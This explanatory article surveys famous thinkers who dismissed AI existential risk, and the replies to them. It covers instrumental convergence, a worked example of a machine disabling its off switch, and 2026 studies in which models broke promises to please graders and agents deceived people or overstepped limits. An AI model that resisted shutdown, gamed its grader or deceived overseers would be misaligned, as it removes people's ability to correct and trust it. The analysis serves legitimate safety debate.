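# Renowned public intellectuals who dismissed AI existential risk

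## The argument for AI existential risk and the famous outsiders who rejected it

AI existential risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, including a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Until about 2014, few people besides a small circle of philosophers and programmers discussed the subject. It then reached a mass audience through warnings from famous people such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. Other famous people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher John Searle, answered that the fear was mistaken or misdirected. They disputed different parts of the argument, and some accepted much of it.

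### The core argument

The case exists in many versions. Reduced to essentials, the core argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than people are.
2. The goals of those systems may not match ours, and present training methods cannot ensure that they do.
3. Most goals make resources and continued operation useful.
4. Such systems could prevail against human resistance.

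If all four hold, an AI system could take control to pursue a goal that nobody chose, and people could not regain control.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much longer version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems in use will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of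 damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. The first two correspond to premise 1 above, and the next three correspond roughly to premises 2, 3 and 4. The sixth is a value judgement that the short version assumes.

Because the steps are conditional, their probabilities multiply. Carlsmith gave the first step about 65 per cent and the whole chain about 5 per cent, which implies roughly 8 per cent for the other five steps together. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent. A person can therefore find most of the argument plausible and still reach a low total, though slight doubts about every step may still leave a risk worth worrying about.

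Premise 1 concerns superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Carlsmith thinks it is possible largely for physical reasons. The brain runs on about 20 watts and must fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computer chips cycle about ten million times faster, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is a safety advocate, meaning someone who argues publicly that the risk is serious. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) makes a simpler argument. He points out that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and he sees no compelling reason for this improvement to level off just short of the human level. Many advocates also expect an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves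 AI at an accelerating rate. Carlsmith's argument relies less on this. Slower progress would not undermine premise 1, but it would give people more time to react.

Premise 2 is about alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is merely incompetent, in Carlsmith's terms, while a misaligned system competently pursues something its designers did not want. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they often reward a measurable substitute, which may not match their intentions. One agent that earned reward for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The example appears in a survey of such failures by the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the risk argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad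 (2026) accepts that some misalignment will occur and escape notice, but doubts that it will grow to catastrophic size. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model, which refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is fair evidence that the model could identify what people would want, but premise 2 depends on how systems behave, and the refusal is weaker evidence of what would determine the behaviour of a far more capable one.

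The general claim behind this worry, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of his examples was an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones training will produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes even the possibility as unrealistic, on the ground that classical decision theory assumes, without argument, that what an agent knows and what it values vary independently. If that criticism is right, it rules out superintelligent sand-counters but not milder mismatches like the tomato example.

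Premise 3 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same means. A machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi has reason to acquire extra computers and to avoid being switched off, because both help it calculate more digits. It need not enjoy power or fear death. Bostrom compares this to filing tax returns, which people with all sorts of aims do even though hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

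Thorstad breaks the step from this modest claim to the alarming conclusion into three stages: power would help with a wide range of goals, a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the rule of law. The core argument needs the third stage, but premise 3 as worded supplies only the first. Premise 2 has to supply the rest, since a system whose goals leave out human welfare would lack the scruples that stop most people from robbing banks. Attempts at a mathematical proof have not closed the gap. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), nobody had yet found a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that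 power is a convergent goal, which leaves the claim without that support but does not refute it.

Without premise 4, a misaligned system would be a damaging accident. Carlsmith notes that contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, while a capable agent with the wrong objective would work against the people trying to stop it. Some advocates compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive, mainly because humans shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did not shape human evolution. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, describes how AI could defeat humanity. In the ending that Pinker quotes with disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an AI waits until alignment looks solved, covers prairies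 and icecaps with factories, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, said that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, also includes a slower route, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence without a decisive battle.

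### The outside critics

Here, "outside critic" means a person famous for work outside AI research who publicly rejects or plays down AI existential risk. The term excludes AI researchers with similar doubts, such as Yann LeCun. The best-known figures in the dispute come from several fields, and two fit the term only loosely.

| Person | Field and source of fame | Part of the core argument in dispute |
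|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker | Harvard psychologist; *The Language Instinct*, *Enlightenment Now* | All four premises |
| John Searle | Berkeley philosopher; the Chinese Room thought experiment | Premises 2 and 3: computers have no goals of their own |
| Noam Chomsky | Linguist and political activist; a founder of modern linguistics | Premise 1, as a prospect worth planning for |
| Ted Chiang | Science-fiction writer; the story behind the film *Arrival* | Premise 3: the ruthless machine is a portrait of capitalism |
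| Tyler Cowen | Economist; the blog *Marginal Revolution* | The speed that many advocates add to premise 1 |
| Daniel Dennett | Tufts philosopher; books on consciousness and evolution | None outright; warned of "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass as human beings |
| Jaron Lanier | Virtual-reality pioneer and author | None outright; worries more about manipulation |

Pinker's attack is the broadest. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, contains an objection to every premise: that intelligence is a collection of separate skills with no single scale, that engineers test what they build, that being smart differs from wanting something, and that an AI without human helpers would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker also holds that goals are extraneous to intelligence. This is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but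 Pinker draws the opposite lesson from it.

Searle's objection is narrower and, if it works, more radical. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him denying that superintelligent computers could rise up and kill us "all by themselves", since they have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The qualification "all by themselves" allows that people could do terrible things with computers.

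Chomsky accepts more of the argument than the headlines suggest. In a May 2023 interview, *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Polychroniou, 2023), he was asked whether future engineering might match or surpass human capabilities. He said it quite possibly would, if capability means performance. He also warned of severe threats from AI without careful control, and said that taking humans out of the evaluation of missile warnings would end civilisation. That is an existential risk involving AI, though it arises from human folly and doesn't require superintelligence.

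Dennett hardly belongs among the dismissers. According to the archived list of signatories, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which names extinction as a risk, as did the philosopher David Chalmers and the astronomer Martin Rees.

Other critics question where the story came from instead of disputing the premises. The science writer Philip Ball, in his autumn 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties, including most of the academics in a large survey, share the concern. A self-serving warning can still be true, so the dispute over motives settles little about the four premises.

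### Warnings and dismissals since 2014

Chomsky had already called the singularity "science fiction" in a 2013 interview with Nikola Danaylov, who used the phrase in the title of the posted interview (Danaylov, 2013, *Noam Chomsky on AI*). The singularity is a supposed moment when machine intelligence races beyond human intelligence. The argument reached the mass media in 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking warned that AI could "spell the end of the human race". The New York Review of Books published Searle's review of Bostrom in its issue of 9 October 2014.

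In 2015 Edge, an online salon for scientists and writers, asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) answered that fearing computers would run amok was a waste of emotional energy and projected the psychology of dominant males onto machines. His book *Enlightenment Now* made the case to a much larger readership three years later.

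On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the warners' most effective document, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The statement gives no probability and no mechanism, which helps to explain how people with quite different views could sign it. Within weeks Chomsky told Piers Morgan on British television that AI might conceivably "move on independently" but that this was "such a remote contingency" compared with climate change and nuclear war, as The News International reported.

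The dispute grew personal in autumn 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic (text reprinted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout, 2026). On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. By Pinker's account, Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), calling such debates a spectator sport and standing by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied at length on 6 October, and Pinker published a longer rejoinder on 23 November. On 27 November the writer Michael Shermer released a podcast with Pinker titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

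### AI in December 2026

Several dismissals relied on forecasts about the technology that now look wrong. Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" in 2015, and said in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, a system competent across the whole range of human tasks. Chomsky complained that he had been hearing for 60 years about computers that never arrived, in remarks preserved in Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover (Video)*. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally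 Correct*, gathers this record despite some sympathy with the sceptics. Since 2024, the length of the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled every three to four months. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. This evidence bears on premise 1 far more than on the other three. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models began improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast from October 2025, and thinks that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the present speed-up. Williams still thinks that superintelligence may be slower to arrive, more uneven and less powerful than the advocates expect.

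## Pinker's claim that doom scenarios project male dominance onto machines

Steven Pinker's best-known objection to doom scenarios is that even a machine far more capable than any person would pose little threat, because it would have no reason to take control. He thinks people who expect otherwise have mistaken a trait of aggressive human males for a property of intelligence.

### The argument

Pinker made the case in his 2015 answer to Edge. He accepts that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, because he regards thinking as computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". He doubts that such a machine would turn on its makers. Having said that engineers will build in safeguards, he considers whether an AI would deliberately disable them, and replies: "Why would it want to?" His reasoning has four steps:

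1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. The human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate.
3. People design AI systems, so these systems need not contain anything like those circuits.
4. A superintelligent machine would therefore have no motive of its own to depose its masters.

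In an extract from *Enlightenment Now* printed in Popular Science, Pinker calls the confusion of intelligence with motivation the "first fallacy" of the robot-uprising story. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through natural selection, an inherently competitive process. A designed system, he says, could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. He compares the fear of a takeover to a fear that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

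In his Edge answer, Pinker also finds it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", with full problem-solving ability and no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate civilisation. As a diagnosis of the people who worry, the remark is not evidence about machines, but it has some force as a counterexample, since intelligent people vary widely in their appetite for violence. Women, however, also gather resources and avoid being killed, because both help with nearly any other goal.

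Other writers repeated the argument. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted both the alpha-male passage and the "female lines" remark in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He added that a computer which "wants" something must have emotions, and cited the science writer Michael Chorost, who had observed that an AI with wants would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. When Shermer made a similar case in *Skeptic*, Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that it had little to do with the problems AI safety researchers study. In 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a version of the argument in Scientific American, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, whose subheading says that AI never needed to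 evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

### Power without a lust for power

Pinker and the people he criticizes agree on his first step, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom opens his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent safety advocate, about old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to a human. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than the alien, which would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and offspring.

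Pinker accuses the pessimists of projecting human aggression onto machines, while Bostrom warns against projecting human decency onto them. If goals are separate from intelligence, then intelligence alone doesn't make a machine domineering or altruistic.

The disagreement is over premise 3, on the usefulness of resources and continued operation. Pinker obscures this by listing "amassing resources" next to "dominating rivals" as evolved goals. The wish to dominate rivals may well be peculiar to certain animals, but an agent can have a reason to gather resources without having inherited a desire for them.

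Seven years before Pinker's Edge answer, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. At the conference where Omohundro presented this argument, Ron Arkin spoke about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the posted version of his talk, that even a chess robot would resist being turned off.

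Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later compressed the argument. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The same reasoning gives it reasons to get more resources, copy itself, improve its algorithms and resist any change to its goal. Omohundro reports that critics called this an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence and said it applied only to evolved systems. He replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. He also names exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, and says he has seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals is extremely hard.

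Stuart Russell illustrated the argument with an example when LeCun posted the *Terminator* article online in September 2019. According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had programmed in any hatred, survival instinct or "testosterone". Zador objected that an omnipotent robot would have many gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid. His reply is relevant to Pinker's argument because the core argument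 for AI risk requires a loss of human control but not malice.

In Bostrom's broader version, a software agent can copy itself, so it may care little about any particular body and a great deal about keeping its goal. Even an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using extra resources to check the count, as long as it gives up nothing it values by doing so. Popular retellings often omit Bostrom's limits on this claim. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile if they are hard to obtain or if rivals of similar power already hold them. He expects unlimited acquisition chiefly from a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition.

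### A machine with ten days of work

A small calculation illustrates the reply. Suppose a machine gets one unit of whatever it values each day for ten days, but there is a 50 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off permanently after day five. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 5 units from the first five days and 2.5 from the rest, for a total of 7.5. If it spends one day disabling the switch, it works the other nine days and gets 9. The result is the same whether the units are cups of coffee, digits of pi or patients cured.

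More generally, if *p* is the chance of a switch-off, leaving the switch alone yields an average of 10 − 5*p*. Disabling it yields 9, which is better when *p* exceeds 20 per cent. The calculation has no term for pride, fear or ambition. Russell's robot acts at any risk, however small, only because it loses nothing by pressing its button.

The result changes when the assumptions do. Each row below gives the expected units for both choices.

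| Assumption | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | 7.5 | 9 |
| The chance of a switch-off is only 10 per cent | 9.5 | 9 |
| Only work done in the first five days counts | 5 | 4 |
| Operators have a one-in-four chance of catching the attempt and stopping the machine at once | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| The machine values leaving the switch alone at 2 units | 9.5 | 9 |
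| It still values this at 2 units, but the job lasts 100 days | 54.5 | 99 |
| The machine values what its operators want, and they switch it off only if its work has become harmful | 7.5 | 4 |

The machine must therefore have a goal that extends beyond the moment it is switched off. LeCun made this point about the coffee robot, which has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. The machine must also know about the switch and be able to tamper with it with little effort and little risk of getting caught. Zador pressed this second point in the 2019 exchange, arguing that people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. These objections are strong at today's level of capability but weaken as systems get better at avoiding detection, so the example depends partly on premises 1 and 4.

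Suppose now that the machine values being correctable, meaning that it values people's ability to stop or change it for its own sake. If it assigns this a value of 2 units, that is enough to protect the switch in the ten-day job. In the 100-day job, the machine gains 46.5 units by tampering, so 2 units is too little to deter it. Developers could try to forbid tampering no matter how much the machine would gain. Such a rule would favour leaving the switch alone in every case, but developers would have to instil it reliably, and according to premise 2, present methods cannot guarantee this.

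Russell favours machines that are uncertain about what people want. In the table's last row, there is an even chance that the machine's work will do harm worth one unit a day after day five, and the operators will switch it off only in that case. If the machine disables the switch, it earns 4 units in the first five days and then has an even chance of gaining or losing 5, so its expected total is 4. Leaving the switch alone is better, because the operators will prevent only days of work that the machine would itself count as losses. This holds only if the machine trusts the operators to identify those days correctly.

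LeCun thought that such safeguards would be easy to add and compared them to the brakes on a car. This is a claim about engineering, and therefore about premise 2. Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. The reason need not involve male psychology, because in many situations the safeguards would stop the machine from finishing its work. It remains an open question how many real systems will have goals of that kind and be in such situations.

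### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals favour staying on, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which appeared in its final form in 2021. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each, and collects a reward that depends on the state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much later rewards count. They defined the power of a state *s* as

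Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\* is the total discounted reward the best possible policy would collect starting from *s*, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is an agent's average ability to achieve its goals, across the goals it might have.

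The main proof works by shuffling rewards among outcomes. In a simple example, an agent can end in one of three states, Off, A or B, and can choose freely between A and B if it stays on. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. With 99 alternatives to Off and a different reward for each state, staying on is best in 99 per cent of the shufflings. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all those available after another, at least as many shufflings favour the first action as the second.

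The result is not true merely by definition. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is less likely to be the best one.

Thorstad raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence of existential risk. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown and preserving options, which is far less than seeking permanent control. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

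In his second, more ingenious objection, the designers replace the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is then easy to remove, or a sensible agent would ignore the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much alike. In the latter case, the number of states the agent can reach by staying on is not much of a guide to its behaviour either.

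Thorstad also notes that an agent acts on the goals it has. An agent that values Off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would have made it do otherwise. Predicting real behaviour therefore requires knowing which goals developers are likely to produce. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the neglect of this question designer neutrality. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner grants that LeCun and Zador had a good point here. He agrees that people choose an AI's objective, and that somebody has to explain why the chosen objective would reward power-seeking. He also identifies a mistake in their reasoning that Pinker makes too. The fact that evolution produces a survival instinct does not imply that nothing else can.

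In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and working out what she would probably choose. In a one-off choice between any two options, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options, she leans slightly towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

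Gallow's result differs from Turner's partly because Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. An agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to seize more computers. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is wise to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stockpiling resources.

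Even the surviving bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rationality in choosing means does not require keeping one's goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, holds that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

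These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would be catastrophic by default. They give less support to Pinker's conclusion that a machine would have no motive. The ten-day calculation concerns a machine that values steady output over a period, so it does not rely on random goals, and companies have obvious reasons to want machines that keep working towards an objective. Gallow concludes that people cannot easily identify the dangers of AI by reasoning alone and should do more careful empirical work.

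### Systems that are neither evolved nor fully designed

Pinker's contrast between evolved and designed systems assumes that designers decide a system's goals. This fits older software better than current models. Developers choose the data, tasks and scoring method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Nobody directly specifies the motives that result. In that respect training resembles natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left descendants and produced people who care about food, friendship and status.

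Training differs from evolution in ways that support Pinker's claim. Models do not fight over mates or territory, and developers can change the scoring when they dislike the result. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might acquire human motives by imitation rather than evolution.

Training can give a simple system the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. It collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems meet a much wider range of situations in training. Turner has since warned against treating reward as a trained system's goal. He argues that reward strengthens the circuits that produced a behaviour, and that what those circuits aim at is a separate question. His warning also limits the theorems, which describe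 agents that act optimally for a given reward.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI have since tested whether training makes models pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines this reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that serves its grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the experiment had to make the two conflict.

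The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then gave both copies the same work and compared the results. They planted the beliefs through training because a model may disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or suspect a test. To check the method, they first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

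They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's tendency to choose the grader's preference also rose over the run across 14 programming tests of neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average,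 compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The findings come from programming tasks and from snapshots without safety training, so they do not give a rate for finished products. However, Højmark and colleagues cite related signs in models from other developers. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not express any thought about it.

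These results partly support Pinker. The snapshots showed no wish to dominate anyone, and changing what the late one believed the grader rewarded made it keep its promise far more often, so Chorost's remark about rewards and punishments seems apt. But the experiment contradicts the assumption that a system without an evolutionary history will have only the motives its designers intend. OpenAI did not set out to build a model that would break its word to please a grader, and that tendency grew as training went on.

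What the results imply for premise 3 depends on whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The method cannot distinguish the two, because both produce the same behaviour while a grader is watching. The behaviour could differ once oversight ends, since a model with another aim would then have no reason to go on pleasing anyone. A model that seeks approval for its own sake has an incentive to take over the grading process. The experiment did not test for either outcome.

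Evidence from working agents is similarly mixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents which joined an attack on another company during a test most often did so to learn how the test was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents broke rules as a means to an end, as Omohundro and Russell predicted, and showed no sign of an alpha-male drive for dominance. Their goals were also short-term. In the ten-day example, a machine that finishes its work before the switch-off gains nothing by disabling the switch, so the absence of long-term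 power-seeking among agents with short tasks is weak evidence about agents with goals months or years ahead.

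## Pinker's claim that ordinary engineering will keep AI safe

Pinker also argues that a machine's makers would find and correct a dangerous goal before the machine controlled anything important. He regards safety as a normal part of building things and sees no reason AI should be an exception.

### The argument

In the *Enlightenment Now* extract in Popular Science, Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, design to satisfy several conditions at once, test before use and keep adjusting. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker, 2019) supports this with the history of accidents. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death at work, at home and on the roads. Governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, and the rates fell by more than 95 per cent from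 their peaks. Pinker says people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened and engineers would one morning hand control of the physical world to untested machines. In his 2015 answer to Edge, he had also argued that slow progress would leave plenty of time for feedback.

Pinker grants that one can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof. His advice is "Don't build one."

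The points about testing and multiple conditions challenge premise 2 of the core argument, the alignment premise. The point about small steps also bears on premise 4, because people who extend a machine's powers gradually have many chances to stop it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and reject the idea that AI is a separate species.

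The accident record is good evidence that societies can make dangerous technology safer. But engineers learned from deaths that had already happened. This method works if people can survive the early failures and those failures are similar enough to later ones for engineers to learn from them. Pinker's gradualism gives some reason to expect this of AI, whereas the core argument for existential risk describes a failure that people could not reverse.

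Many safety advocates would gladly follow the advice about the Doomsday Computer, but they worry that nobody can enforce it, since companies and governments have strong incentives to build ever more capable systems. A system can also become hard to switch off through sensible decisions, without anyone aiming to make it tamper-proof. A company that wants reliable service will run its system in several data centres with backup power, and customers will give the system access to more of their accounts because that makes it more useful.

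### Are the scenarios self-refuting?

Pinker also rejects King Midas stories, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given too literally. A machine meant to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. One meant to make paper clips turns all the matter within reach into paper clips, including human bodies. One meant to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker says that only in a television comedy does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it. He calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people who can design an omnipotent AI but would give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request.

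Pinker said an intelligent system would interpret requests in context. This has held up well as a prediction about language, since current models interpret everyday requests that way. In September 2026 he still put the paper-clip machine first among the scenarios he considers preposterous.

The usual reply is that a system can understand an intention without being motivated to follow it, just as a swindler may understand exactly what a customer wants without trying to provide it. Pinker separates intelligence from goals, so he can't also assume that a machine smart enough to grasp our wishes will adopt them. He says that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence". That is plausible for the goals a system already has, but being good at balancing those goals doesn't give the system a goal it lacks.

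Developers can leave a goal out of a system by rewarding a measurable substitute for it, as they did with the tomato-watering agent. If the system can get the same score by doing the job or by appearing to do it, the score does not favour actually doing it. Greater intelligence may make this worse, since a system that understands both the intention and the measure can see where they differ. The disaster could therefore happen even with an intelligent machine. People would still have to miss the problem, though, so Pinker's point about testing holds.

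In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a conversation between the two men, Russell described how Facebook once designed its software for choosing what people see to maximize click-through, the rate at which people click on what they are shown. Clicks are easy to count but a poor guide to what is good for users. According to Russell, such algorithms do not represent the existence of human beings, yet they learn to manipulate people to get a better score. Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about click-through, LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years before because it was the incorrect objective.

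Russell told this anecdote to argue against LeCun, but it also supports Pinker's claim. Competent engineers gave a system the wrong goal and released it to a huge number of people, then noticed the mistake and changed the goal. They could change it because the algorithm had no way to stop them.

### The conversation with Stuart Russell

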